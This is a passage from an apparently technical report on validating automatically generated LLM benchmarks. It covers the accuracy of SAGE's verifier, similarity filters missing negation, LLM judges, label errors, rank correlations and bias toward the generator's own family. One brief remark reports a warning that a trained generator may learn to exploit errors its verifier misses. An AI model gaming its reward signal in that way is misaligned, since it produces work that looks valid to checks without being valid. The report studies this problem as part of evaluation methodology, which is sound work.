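The SAGE verifier accepted 91.8% of the trained generator's variants, compared with 85.8% of those from Qwen2.5-Max, a much larger model that worked from written instructions. This comparison favours SAGE because its generator, unlike Qwen2.5-Max, was trained to satisfy that verifier. The higher pass rate does not show that SAGE's variants are better.

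The manual check, which is more independent, found that 86.6% of 350 variants were valid. With a sample of that size, the true share could be between about 83% and 90%.

The published results for the verifier help explain the difference. On 1,124 test variants with human judgements, it had an accuracy of 90.21%, a recall of 94.5% and an F1 of 94.3%. Recall is the share of valid variants that it accepted. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of accepted variants that were valid:

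F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Solving this gives a precision of 94.1%. Now let v be the share of test variants that were valid. The verifier wrongly rejected 5.5% of these, or 0.055v. A precision of 94.1% means that it wrongly accepted 0.945v × (1 ÷ 0.941 − 1), or about 0.059v. The two kinds of mistake must add up to the 9.79% that it got wrong, so v is about 0.86. This gives the approximate numbers behind the percentages:

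| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid variants | 910 | 53 | 963 |
| Invalid variants | 57 | 104 | 161 |

The verifier therefore accepted 57 of 161 invalid variants, or 35%. Its accuracy was still high because so few of the test variants were invalid. A verifier that accepted everything would have an accuracy of 86% and an F1 of 92.3%, only slightly below the published figures. The same calculation suggests that the version with three separate judgements accepted about two-thirds of the invalid variants.

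How many bad variants end up in a benchmark also depends on how many the generator produces. If the verifier makes mistakes at the same rates as in the test, the results would be:

| Valid before filtering | Pass rate | Invalid among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92% | 2% |
| 86% | 86% | 6% |
| 70% | 77% | 14% |
| 50% | 65% | 27% |

SAGE's results do not fit any row of the table. At a pass rate of about 92%, 2% of the variants should be invalid, but the manual check found 13.4%. Either the manual checkers were stricter than the original annotators, or the verifier misses more faults in SAGE's variants than in the test set.

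Some evidence supports the second explanation. The verifier accepted every critical-testing variant in the pass-rate test, yet the manual check found that this type met the requirements less often than simpler types. Li and colleagues warn that a generator may learn to exploit errors that the verifier misses. The reward step can't be the main cause, though, because the pass rate was already 90.5% before it and rose by only 1.3 points.

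Li and colleagues argue that a variant of the wrong type may still be a useful test, since it usually changes the question in a challenging way. That is reasonable if the label is correct and only one option fits. But the 86.6% combines all three requirements, so the share of wrong labels could be anything up to 13.4%.

### Is SAGE 25 times cheaper?

Li and colleagues report that their experiments cost about $284, compared with $7,064 for the human annotation in HellaSwag-Pro, and describe this as a 25-fold reduction. But they trained SAGE on that annotation, so someone starting without it would have to pay for the annotation as well.

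| | First benchmark | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgements | $7,064 | $0 |
| Training and generation | $284 | at most $284 |
| Total | $7,348 | at most $284 |
| Per variant, for 16,800 variants | 44 cents | at most 1.7 cents |

The first benchmark costs 4% more than HellaSwag-Pro but has 50% more variants. The large saving starts with the second benchmark, which probably costs even less than $284, because that figure includes training and comparisons that don't need to be repeated.

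The first benchmark might also cost less than the figure in the table. The verifier's training and test sets together contain 11,220 judgements, fewer than half of the 24,260 needed for HellaSwag-Pro. At 29 cents each, they would cost about $3,270. It is unclear whether even fewer would be enough, because Li and colleagues did not vary the number.

The total seems to cover computing and model fees but not the time of the people who checked the 350 variants. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 29 hours and cost $350 at $12 an hour. Including that would more than double the cost of a second benchmark, but the total would still be under 4 cents per variant.

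These savings apply only if the old verifier works on the new questions. Li and colleagues used it on MMLU without further training, but report no separate manual check of the results. They advise expert review for medicine and law, and note that a new field may need its own types of variant and some new human judgements. A hospital would therefore probably pay closer to the price of a first benchmark, with reviewers paid medical wages.

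### Why similarity and fluency filters miss negation

SelfPrompt filters examples by cosine similarity, which responds strongly to topic and wording. Adding "not" to a sentence leaves almost every word in place, so the negated sentence can score as more similar to the original than a faithful paraphrase that replaces nearly all the words.

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about research grants that are identical except that one has "may" where the other has "may very well". Their similarity is 0.96, and it rises to 0.98 after one of them is negated. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) explains that this kind of similarity depends mainly on the topic and leaves out information such as negation.

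In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested a working software system's filter for blocking rewrites that change an instruction's meaning. One rewrite changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness. Its similarity to the original was 0.96, far above the cut-off of 0.60, so the filter approved it. The filter approved every rewrite in the test, including all 56 harmful ones and all 15 faithful ones.

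A stricter cut-off would not have solved the problem, because the similarity scores of the harmful changes (0.83 to 0.9997) and the faithful rewrites (0.87 to 0.99) overlapped almost completely. The filter did even worse than it did on negation when "must" became "should" or when a quantity changed. These were its worst cases, and both could matter a great deal in a medical or legal question.

This was a small, single-author study, and Frias does not conclude that embeddings are useless. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared the same number of words with the original, the two best embedding models gave the paraphrase the higher similarity in 79% to 90% of comparisons. But real rewrites are not matched on shared words, and switching to one of those models did not fix the filter.

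Fluency filters are even less suited to the task, because they usually do not compare a sentence with the original. "Administer the study drug" is as fluent as "withhold the study drug", so both pass.

Deliberately negated questions cause the opposite difficulty, because their meaning is supposed to change and neither filter looks at whether the label changed too.

### Language models as judges

A language model can read the original, the variant and the label together, so it can in principle catch what these filters miss. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) used an automatic check on reworded questions, and human judgements matched its decisions on 96.9% to 98.0% of 1,072 pairs. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) kept a paraphrase only if every automatic judge accepted it, and people agreed in over 92% of about 1,250 cases. The two papers list the same number of pairs for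 each of three benchmarks, so they probably report largely the same annotations.

Both checks also seem to cover only the questions that the automatic judges kept. They suggest that few bad paraphrases got through, but do not show how many good ones the judges rejected. Results for other material are less favourable. In *SPENCE* (2026), people judged just over 85% of 300 paraphrased database questions to be equivalent to the originals, even though these questions had also passed a filter.

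*MIRROR* (2026) reports almost no wrong labels in a set that language models had written and verified. One author checked 420 items and disagreed with the automatic label on 42, but attributed only one disagreement to a labelling error. The rest were borderline cases or failures to read a model's answer correctly. The same author settled the disagreements, so a second reader might have found more errors.

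For multiple-choice questions, *BenchMarker* (2026) found that GPT-5 detected badly written items better than SAQUET, an earlier tool. This makes GPT-5 useful for finding confusing questions, although a well-written question can still have the wrong label.

The most informative study, *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026), measured how many bad labels LLM judges find. It used pairs of sentences in which one is supposed to be more acceptable than the other. About 20 people had judged each of 348 English pairs, and for 19 pairs no majority supported the recorded label. Tang and Qu then gave the pairs to Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna.

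| Judge | Agreement with the human majority | Unsupported labels found |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 87% | 47% |
| Five people, by majority | 93% | 44% |
| Language models choosing the better sentence | 94% to 95% | 9% to 20% |
| Language models rating each sentence separately | 81% to 90% | 38% to 52% |

When the models chose between the two sentences, they agreed with the majority more often than a panel of five people did, but missed at least 80% of the unsupported labels. As with SAGE's verifier, high agreement is easy to get when most labels are right. A judge that never questioned a label would agree with the majority on about 95% of these pairs.

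With separate ratings, the models found more unsupported labels but raised many more false alarms. Telling the models which sentence was supposed to be better and asking whether native speakers would agree did not solve this problem either. The English percentages are imprecise because they are based on only 19 unsupported labels. When choosing between sentences in 1,693 Quebec French pairs, the models found 38% to 46% of the unsupported labels, closer to the 50% that one person found.

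The false alarms tended to fall on pairs that were harder for models. Tang and Qu tested ten open models on the English and French pairs. Among the pairs whose labels people supported, the models scored 18.9 points lower on those that Gemini's ratings had flagged than on the rest. In one French pair, 92% of the people preferred a sentence with "copinages" to the same sentence with "plugs", but six of the seven automatic checks flagged the pair and only two of the ten models favored the "copinages" sentence.

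Deleting all the flagged pairs therefore raised the models' average score by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number at random. In a Dutch repeat of the experiment, the increase was 1.6 points. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so the harm is mainly to the scores.

Tang and Qu suggest that the judges and the tested models may share preferences because they learned from similar text. Their evidence concerns grammar and models with up to 9 billion parameters, so it may not fully apply to altered knowledge questions. But a robustness benchmark could easily have the same problem. If a language model misreads a negated question, it may reject the correct label, and the benchmark then loses a question that other models would also have misread. Having people check the rejected questions before deleting them would avoid this.

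### What wrong labels do to the scores

Filtering out hard but valid questions makes models look more robust than they are. Wrong labels make them look less robust, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

For two perfectly robust models with true accuracies of 90% and 80% on four-option questions, the earlier calculation for Set 2 gives these scores:

| Wrong labels | Better model | Weaker model | Gap |
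|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| 5% | 86% | 76% | 9.3 points |
| 13.4% | 78% | 70% | 8.2 points |

If all of SAGE's invalid variants had wrong labels, the better model would appear to lose about 12 points and the other about 10, even though neither has a robustness weakness. The gap between their scores would also shrink, making it harder to tell which model is better. If the two scores come from separate samples of questions, detecting the difference with the same confidence takes more than twice as many questions as with perfect labels.

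A builder who has estimated the share of wrong labels, w, can reverse the calculation:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − w ÷ 3) ÷ (1 − 4w ÷ 3)

Wrong labels could explain all of GPT-4o's drop from 74.2% to 65.7% on SAGE's HellaSwag variants. If 13.4% of the labels are wrong, its corrected robust accuracy is 74.5%. If only half of the invalid variants have wrong labels, the corrected figure is 69.7%, and about half of the drop remains. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 71.5% to 35.7%, and the full correction raises the lower score only to 38.0%, so wrong labels can't explain a drop of that size.

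GPT-4o probably has a real weakness, since it lost 18 points on the human-checked HellaSwag-Pro. The correction is also rough, because some variants have five options and the wrong labels may be concentrated in certain types of variant. Li and colleagues report a drop of 11.4 points for GPT-4o, which does not match the two accuracies beside it. Still, a manual check of a few hundred variants is enough to show that the result for the strongest model depends heavily on the quality of the labels.

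Wrong labels in a real benchmark can reverse the order of models, although in the formula they only narrow the gap between them. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, report that about 5% of GSM8K's questions are invalid. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last before these were corrected and second afterwards. A change that large is possible when the models' scores are close together and the faulty questions affect some models more than others.

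*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) found that benchmark builders often copy wrong labels from an older benchmark into a new one. One model in the study agreed with the suspected wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models, possibly because it had seen the benchmark during training. A robustness set built from public questions can inherit the same errors, and will then score a model higher for having memorised them.

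### Finding wrong labels after testing

Comparing several models' answers to a test can help locate its incorrect labels. If the models with the highest total scores tend to get a question wrong while weaker ones get it right, its label may be wrong. Truong and colleagues used this and two related signals to choose questions for experts to review in nine benchmarks. Up to 84% of the flagged questions had clear flaws. The calculation takes about a minute for 1,000 questions, so expert review accounts for nearly all the cost.

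Land used a similar method and found that 81% of the flagged items were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. But such methods can miss flawed questions. The signals in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* caught only two to four of the nine questions that experts had marked as flawed in a sample of 373.

They can also flag valid questions, particularly in a robustness benchmark. If the strongest models are the most likely to overlook a "not", their answers to a valid negated question will look like their answers to a mislabelled one, and someone will have to read the question to tell which it is.

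## Testing whether an automatic set ranks models as a human set does

A cheap set with some wrong labels may still be good enough for choosing between models if it ranks them in the same order as a human-annotated set would. To check this, researchers run the same models on both sets and calculate a rank correlation. The result depends heavily on which models they run and which score they rank them by.

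### Calculating a rank correlation

Spearman's correlation, written ρ, compares each model's positions in two rankings. If d is the difference between a model's two positions, n is the number of models and no two models tie, then

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

The result lies between −1 and 1, and unrelated rankings give a value around 0.

Li and colleagues used this measure to compare SAGE's variants of HellaSwag questions with HellaSwag-Pro, the set that people checked. Seven models had scores on both.

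| Model | Robust accuracy, HellaSwag-Pro | Rank | Robust accuracy, SAGE | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 41.52% | 1 | 35.05% | 3 | 4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 41.27% | 2 | 35.46% | 1 | 1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 41.21% | 3 | 35.14% | 2 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 40.91% | 4 | 34.78% | 4 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 40.21% | 5 | 34.26% | 5 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 39.80% | 6 | 33.14% | 7 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 39.13% | 7 | 33.43% | 6 | 1 |

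The last column adds up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48 ÷ 336 = 0.857.

Kendall's correlation, written τ, looks at pairs of models instead:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs

SAGE reverses the order of three of the 21 pairs formed by the seven models: Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral, and the two smaller Gemma models. Kendall's τ is therefore (18 − 3) ÷ 21 = 0.714. It is easier to interpret than Spearman's ρ because it can be converted to the share of pairs that keep their order, here 86%. τ is usually lower than ρ on the same data, so a τ from one study and a ρ from another are not comparable.

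### What seven models can show

A correlation based on seven models is very imprecise. The standard approximation for a 95% interval converts ρ to another scale, adds and subtracts a margin, and converts the ends back:

z = ½ × ln((1 + ρ) ÷ (1 − ρ)), with a margin of 1.96 ÷ √(n − 3)

For SAGE, z is 1.28 and the margin is 0.98, so the interval for ρ runs from about 0.3 to 0.98, and the agreement could be anywhere from fairly weak to almost perfect. Li and colleagues report a p-value of 0.014, but this is only evidence against the two rankings being unrelated. Few people would have expected them to be unrelated, since both sets apply the same seven types of variant to the same benchmark.

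The seven models also score within 2.4 points of each other on HellaSwag-Pro. The reference scores appear to come from the benchmark's 5,600 English variants. If so, the gap between two models has a 95% margin of error of about 1.8 points, assuming the models' errors are independent. Only three of the 21 pairs differ by more than that, and all three include Gemma-2-2B, the weakest model. SAGE puts these three pairs in the right order.

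For the other 18 pairs, the reference scores are too close to show which model is better. SAGE agrees with the reference on 15 of them, and only nine would be expected by chance, so some of these small differences are probably real. The 1.8-point margin is also somewhat too wide, because the models answered the same questions. The three reversals are not evidence against SAGE, because the models in those pairs differ by at most 0.67 points on HellaSwag-Pro.

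Adding GPT-4o would raise ρ from 0.857 to 0.905 and τ from 0.714 to 0.786, but SAGE would still reverse the same three pairs of models. The correlations would rise because GPT-4o is far ahead of all seven models on both sets, with a robust accuracy of 70.2% on HellaSwag-Pro's English variants and 65.7% on SAGE's.

### When original accuracy produces the agreement

Li and colleagues report even higher correlations for three other scores (1.0 for both original accuracy and the robustness drop, and 0.964 for consistent robust accuracy), but none of them is good evidence that SAGE's variants work.

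The original questions in both sets come from HellaSwag, so the correlation of 1.0 for original accuracy shows only that the models rank alike on two samples from the same benchmark. Original accuracy doesn't depend on the variants, so the correlation is not evidence of their quality.

On the reference set, original accuracy varies by 12.9 points across models and robust accuracy by 2.4, so the order of the drops comes almost entirely from original accuracy. An automatic set that gave every model a robust accuracy of 35% would be useless, but its drops would rank the models by original accuracy and still have a correlation of 0.964 with the reference drops.

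Consistent robust accuracy has the same fault. SAGE follows HellaSwag-Pro, which defines this measure as the share of questions a model gets right in both the original and altered versions, so a model that gets more originals right has more chances to score. For every model, original accuracy multiplied by robust accuracy is only slightly below the published figure, roughly as expected if a right answer to the original were only a weak predictor of a right answer to the altered version.

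A simple way to expose the problem is to see how well original accuracy alone predicts each reference ranking.

| Reference ranking | Correlation with the same score on SAGE | Correlation with original accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 0.857 | 0.750 |
| Robustness drop | 1.000 | 0.964 |
| Consistent robust accuracy | 0.964 | 1.000 |

For consistent robust accuracy, a ranking that ignored SAGE's variants would have matched the human set's ranking more closely than one that used them. The variants help most with robust accuracy, but with seven models the difference between correlations of 0.857 and 0.750 could easily be chance. Li and colleagues conclude that SAGE is a reliable alternative to manual construction. Their data are compatible with that, but a much less useful set could have produced similar correlations.

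A high rank correlation also would not show that the two sets give similar scores. The seven models' robust accuracies are about 6 points lower on SAGE's variants than on HellaSwag-Pro. Accuracy on the original questions is only 1.5 points lower, so harder source questions probably explain only a small part of the gap. Wrong labels would explain less than 3 points even if every invalid variant were mislabeled. A developer who required 40% robust accuracy, for example, would pass five of the seven models on HellaSwag-Pro and none on SAGE.

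### Agreement can depend on what varies

An automatic set may rank one kind of system well and another badly. Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) found this in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, which studies retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. The study tests ordinary question answering rather than robustness, but it directly compares machine-written questions with human ones.

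The study used four datasets, two of which, SQuAD and ASQA, are public and based on Wikipedia. The other two came from the software company Pegasystems, where staff had collected real questions to internal chatbots about a product called Launchpad and about sales. Experts had corrected the answers. Each dataset supplied 94 to 100 human questions, and GPT-4o wrote another 100 from randomly chosen documents.

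In the first experiment, the researchers kept the language model the same and varied the search settings. The system could retrieve one, five, or ten passages, or ten with no minimum relevance. These four settings ranked in much the same order on the machine-written questions as on the human ones. Across the datasets, τ averaged 0.84 when the researchers scored answers with BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, and 0.67 with two other measures of similarity to that answer.

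The agreement nearly disappeared (average τ = 0.08) for context precision, which measures whether the search puts the most relevant passages first. One passage was usually enough to answer a machine-written question, while questions in most of the human sets needed more, so the machine-written questions made the search look easier than it was.

In the second experiment, the search settings stayed fixed and the language model varied between GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and a small Llama model. The human and machine-written questions now produced substantially different rankings. The rankings still agreed well for some combinations of dataset and measure, but for others τ was near zero or negative, so models that ranked lower on the human questions sometimes ranked higher on the machine-written ones.

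Van Elburg and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the human questions were less precise than the ones GPT-4o wrote. One human question in ASQA was "How many state parks are there in Virginia?", and its answer depends on the year. GPT-4o wrote a question about which award a particular actor won at a particular film festival. Models differ in how they handle vague questions, and a set of precise questions reveals little of that difference. This may matter less when comparing search settings, because the same model writes every answer.

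The second explanation is that GPT-4o's questions and reference answers may favour GPT-4o's own style. This can't fully explain the disagreement, because the rankings also differed on two measures that do not use the reference answers. However, GPT-4o-mini did the scoring for those measures and was also one of the systems under test.

Both experiments compared so few systems that Van Elburg and colleagues did not test for statistical significance. Four search settings form only six pairs, so without ties τ can take just seven values. Of the 24 possible orders, four give a τ of at least 0.67, so a random ranking would do that well one time in six. The order was also easy to guess, since systems that retrieved more passages generally scored higher. The 0.84 for search settings is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. The poor agreement in the other experiment is more relevant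 to someone choosing between language models.

### How closely do two natural sets agree?

A correlation of 0.85 might be poor or as good as anyone could expect. One way to judge is to compare it with the correlation between two human-written sets.

*SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) makes this comparison for embedding models. It contains 62,899 short documents written by language models, each on an assigned subject from the Library of Congress classification. The main task is to sort them into 21 subject classes. Bommarito ranked 24 embedding models on this task, then ranked them on two natural collections, passages from Project Gutenberg books and library catalogue records from LCSHBench.

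| Collections compared | ρ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SHELF and Gutenberg | 0.870 | 0.61 to 0.98 |
| SHELF and LCSHBench | 0.765 | 0.43 to 0.96 |
| Gutenberg and LCSHBench | 0.958 | 0.86 to 0.99 |

The two natural collections agree with each other (0.958) more closely than SHELF agrees with either. The intervals overlap, so the difference might be due to chance, but the 0.958 suggests that agreement well above 0.870 is possible.

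Bommarito also set a pass mark before running most of the tests. The four tasks were classification, retrieval, clustering and deciding whether two documents share a subject. At least three had to pass against both natural collections, with each correlation at least 0.6 and its interval entirely above zero. All four passed, with correlations from 0.765 to 0.950. Bommarito already knew the classification result when setting the rule, and the four tasks reuse the same documents and labels, so they are not four separate confirmations.

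The pass mark was fairly low. SAGE's correlation of 0.857, with an interval from 0.3 to 0.98, would meet the same two conditions. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) suggests a stricter standard, under which the correlation should be above 0.9 and the lower end of the interval above 0.75. SAGE's result would fail that standard.

SHELF also shows how much the choice of models matters. When Bommarito removed the three weakest models, the lowest of the eight correlations fell to 0.655, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.93. In a separate check of whether two tasks within SHELF rank models alike, the correlation was 0.450 for the first nine models to finish and 0.815 for the full 24. The first nine were mostly small, cheap models, which someone on a limited budget would be likely to run.

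The scores themselves differed between SHELF and the other two sets. A simple classifier based on word counts scored 0.88 out of 1 on SHELF's documents but only 0.51 on Gutenberg and 0.56 on LCSHBench. Part of the reason is that SHELF's documents name their own subject more often. When Bommarito deleted the words that revealed the subject, scores on SHELF fell by about 3 points, but the order of the models hardly changed.

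### Other comparisons, and what they test

YourBench (2025) is closer to what a hospital or law firm might want, because it uses language models to write a test set from the user's own documents. Bommarito points out that such a set is cheap to renew, but the meaning of its labels depends on the model that wrote them. A hospital could therefore get a test set that misstates the guidelines it was built from.

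Bommarito cites two other studies from 2025. Majurski and Matuszek found that machine-written tests based on real documents can reproduce the rankings of human-curated ones. Gill and colleagues had models write new versions of two reading-comprehension sets, and the new questions were valid under the annotation guidelines but easier for models than the human originals. These findings are compatible, because a set can be easier for every model and still rank them in the same order. But when the best models all score close to 100%, the set becomes less useful for ranking them.

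Van Elburg and colleagues report that ARES, an earlier system for testing document question answering, agreed well with known rankings. But ARES used 150 human judgements per field to calibrate its automatic scoring, so this result does not show that a set can work without human judgements.

The face-recognition study, the largest comparison here, shows that a synthetic set can fail badly. Borsukiewicz and colleagues ran 24 models on 12 sets of computer-generated faces and seven sets of real photographs. Averaged over four error measures, the two best synthetic sets had a correlation of 0.87 with the real ones. ControlFace10k had a correlation of −0.52, so it tended to rank worse models above better ones, and SynMulti-PIE had a correlation of 0.03. Both were designed for evaluation, whereas the two best sets were designed for training.

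Realistic sets did not always rank models well either. The sets that looked least like real photographs ranked them badly, but among the better sets, CemiFace resembled the real images more closely than the two that ranked models best. A builder who checks that machine-written questions read naturally therefore learns little about whether they rank models correctly.

The type of correlation also matters. Pearson's correlation measures how well a straight line fits the scores themselves. In the same study, SynMulti-PIE had an average Pearson correlation of 0.85 with the real sets on one error measure, but a Spearman correlation of −0.10. This is probably because a few very weak models did badly on every set, which produced the high Pearson correlation, while the order of the remaining models was close to random.

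| Comparison | What it ranks | Number | Agreement | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Language models | 7 | ρ = 0.86 | Robustness |
| Van Elburg and colleagues, first experiment | Search settings | 4 | τ = 0.84 on the best measure, 0.08 on context precision | Ordinary ability |
| Van Elburg and colleagues, second experiment | Language models | 4 or 5 | Inconsistent, sometimes negative τ | Ordinary ability |
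| Bommarito | Embedding models | 24 or 25 | ρ = 0.77 to 0.95 | Ordinary ability |
| Borsukiewicz and colleagues | Face-recognition models | 24 | ρ = −0.52 to 0.87 | Ordinary ability |

Only the comparison with seven models tests robustness. The others can't substitute for it, because tests of ordinary ability tend to rank models similarly anyway. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected the published scores of 84 language models on 133 benchmarks. Two underlying numbers per model explained more than 90% of the variation between models on the benchmarks they shared. They also used models' other scores to predict which of two models would do better on a benchmark without running it, and were right for 92.1% of pairs, allowing a margin of five points.

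Two well-made tests of ability should therefore rank models similarly, even if one was built automatically. But models may rank differently on robustness than on ability. On HellaSwag-Pro, Mistral-7B ranked fourth of seven models in original accuracy but first in robust accuracy, although its lead was too small to be certain. An automatic robustness set has to rank such models correctly, and evidence from ability benchmarks does not show that it will.

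### Does the generator favour its own family?

A model may score higher on questions that a related model wrote, because the two learned from similar text and tend to phrase things alike. SAGE's generator belongs to Alibaba's Qwen family, but the seven-model comparison includes no Qwen model, so it cannot show whether Qwen models have an advantage on SAGE.

The main SAGE results include four Qwen models. The table pairs each with the non-Qwen model closest to it in original accuracy on HellaSwag.

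| Qwen model | Original | Robust | Closest other model | Original | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 71.8% | 37.6% | Llama-3.1-70B | 71.5% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.2% | 36.7% | Gemma-3-27B | 66.2% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 60.5% | 34.7% | Gemma-3-4B | 60.8% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 54.1% | 32.5% | Llama-3.2-1B | 53.7% | 31.8% |

The Qwen model has the higher robust accuracy in every pair, by 0.7 to 2.3 points, with a margin of error of about 1 point on each gap. This is consistent with the generator favouring its own family, but also with the Qwen3.5 models, which are newer, being slightly more robust. An advantage of 2 points would move a model from last place to near the top among the seven in the ranking comparison.

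Running the Qwen models on HellaSwag-Pro would not separate the two explanations, because Qwen-Max also wrote that set's variants, which people checked but did not rewrite. If Qwen's phrasing helps Qwen models, it may help them on both sets, and the rank correlation would be high partly because of this shared bias. Detecting the bias would require a reference set written by people, or variants generated by a model from another family.

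The second option is fairly cheap. Suppose generators from families A and B both write variants of the same questions, and one model from each family answers them all:

| | Variants by A | Variants by B |
|---|---|---|
| Model from family A | 72% | 68% |
| Model from family B | 70% | 71% |

Model A scores 4 points higher on its own family's variants than on the other family's. Some of that difference could arise because A's variants are easier, but model B scores 1 point lower on them than on its own family's. The combined own-family advantage is 4 + 1 = 5 points, an average of 2.5 per model. This advantage is enough to change the winner, since each model comes first on its own family's variants.

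Bommarito ran a similar check on SHELF with four language models that sorted documents by subject. Each model's accuracy on documents written by its own model family was between 5.3 points lower and 2.7 points higher than its accuracy on the rest. This is mildly reassuring, but the documents came from different writers and were not equally difficult. Sorting documents by subject also differs from answering questions whose wrong options the generator wrote.

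### When the human set is unfair

When an automatic set and a human set rank models differently, the human set's ranking may be the wrong one. If people wrote the human set to fool one particular model, that set may rank the model too low.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that two models each answer 80% of 1,000 questions correctly and that their errors are unrelated. A builder keeps only the 200 questions that the first model got wrong. On this set the first model scores 0% and the second about 80%, although they are equally good. Keeping the second model's errors instead would reverse the result.

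Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how far this happens in practice. They used a filtering method called AFLite on two inference sets and two sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations:

1. Train a copy of the chosen model on part of the training data, and use it to turn every question into an embedding.
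2. Train many simple classifiers on random portions of the embedded training questions.
3. Remove the test questions that most of these classifiers answer correctly.
4. Repeat with the remaining training questions until the classifiers find few easy ones left to remove.

Each of 18 models was used in turn to filter the data, and all 18 were then tested on each filtered set. Filtering with a stronger model made the set harder for all the models. On MultiNLI, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model.

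The ranking of the models depended on which model had filtered the set. When a model's own base version did the filtering, the model nearly always fell, usually by several places, and never rose. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the other changes in rank were probably noise, because scores on the hardest sets fell within a narrow range. Noise would not explain why models fell so consistently on sets filtered by their own base versions.

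Filtering also kept more of the questions on which the original annotators had disagreed, so the comparison between models depended on the questions with the most doubtful labels.

There is less evidence on human-written sets. Phang and colleagues tested their models on ANLI, whose second and third rounds people had written to make RoBERTa fail. Most models scored near chance on these rounds, but RoBERTa-Large scored well below it. Examples that were merely hard would lower a model's score only to chance, so this result suggests that the writers had found RoBERTa-Large's particular weaknesses. However, only two of the tested models had been targets for the writers, and Phang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about human-written sets in general.

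This matters when ANLI or a similar set is the reference. An automatic set that ranked RoBERTa-Large higher than ANLI does would agree somewhat less with ANLI's ranking but might be fairer. HellaSwag-Pro has less of this problem because its variants did not have to fool a model, although the original HellaSwag questions did go through such a filter, which used models available in 2019.

One precaution is to select questions with several models and then test the selection on others. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *PersistBench*, which tests whether chatbots misuse what they remember about a user. An automatic search looked for examples that made three models fail, and the builders then ran the best candidates on three other models. This reduces the risk that the set exploits one model's quirks, although it may still be harder for models that resemble these six models.

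### A procedure for comparing two sets

Anyone who has a human-annotated reference set can avoid most of these problems at little extra cost by running more models, which is much cheaper than collecting more labels.

1. Decide in advance which score to compare and what result would count as good enough. Robust accuracy is the best choice, since the drop and consistent robust accuracy both depend too heavily on the original questions.

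2. Choose varied models, preferably 20 or more from several families. Most should be about as strong as the ones on the shortlist. If the observed correlation is 0.9, the approximate interval depends on the number of models as follows:

| Models | 95% interval around 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.46 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.83 to 0.94 |

Several sizes of the same model provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models, so the interval for a list drawn from three families is wider than the one in the table.

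3. Calculate the correlation twice, with and without models from the generator's family and any model that the reference was written to fool. If the two results differ much, the sets may be biased for or against those models.

4. Calculate how well original accuracy alone predicts the reference ranking. If the automatic set does no better, its variants have added nothing to the ranking.

5. Report close pairs separately. With GPT-4o added, the SAGE comparison has 28 pairs:

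| Pairs, by gap on the reference set | Number | In the same order on SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o against the other seven (over 28 points) | 7 | 7 |
| Other pairs more than 1.8 points apart | 3 | 3 |
| Pairs too close for the reference to separate | 18 | 15 |

The main weakness is that no pair in the table has a gap between 2.4 and 28 points. Most real choices between models probably lie in that range, so the comparison provides no evidence about them.

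6. Put an interval around the correlation. The approximation used above is good enough for planning. For the final result, a program can draw the same number of models at random from the list, allowing repeats, recalculate the correlation, and do this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Bommarito resampled models in this way, although with 2,000 repetitions.

7. Compare the human set with another human set. If there is only one, split it into two halves and calculate the correlation between them. All variants of a question should go into the same half, or the halves will agree too easily. The automatic set should then face each half separately, because a half contains fewer questions and gives a noisier ranking than the whole.

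Suppose the two halves of the human set correlate at 0.84, and the automatic set's correlation with them averages 0.82. The automatic set then ranks the models about as well as another human set the size of one half would. If the halves correlated at 0.97, the same 0.82 would mean that the automatic set misses information that human annotation provides.

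## Dividing a budget between human and automatic labels

Many specialised fields have no human-annotated reference set for comparison. A builder who can afford a few hundred human checks can instead use them to correct the scores from an automatic set.

### How a small sample corrects a large set

The usual method is prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (*Prediction-Powered Inference*, 2023) developed it for scientists with many machine predictions but few real measurements. They note that survey statisticians already used a similar estimator.

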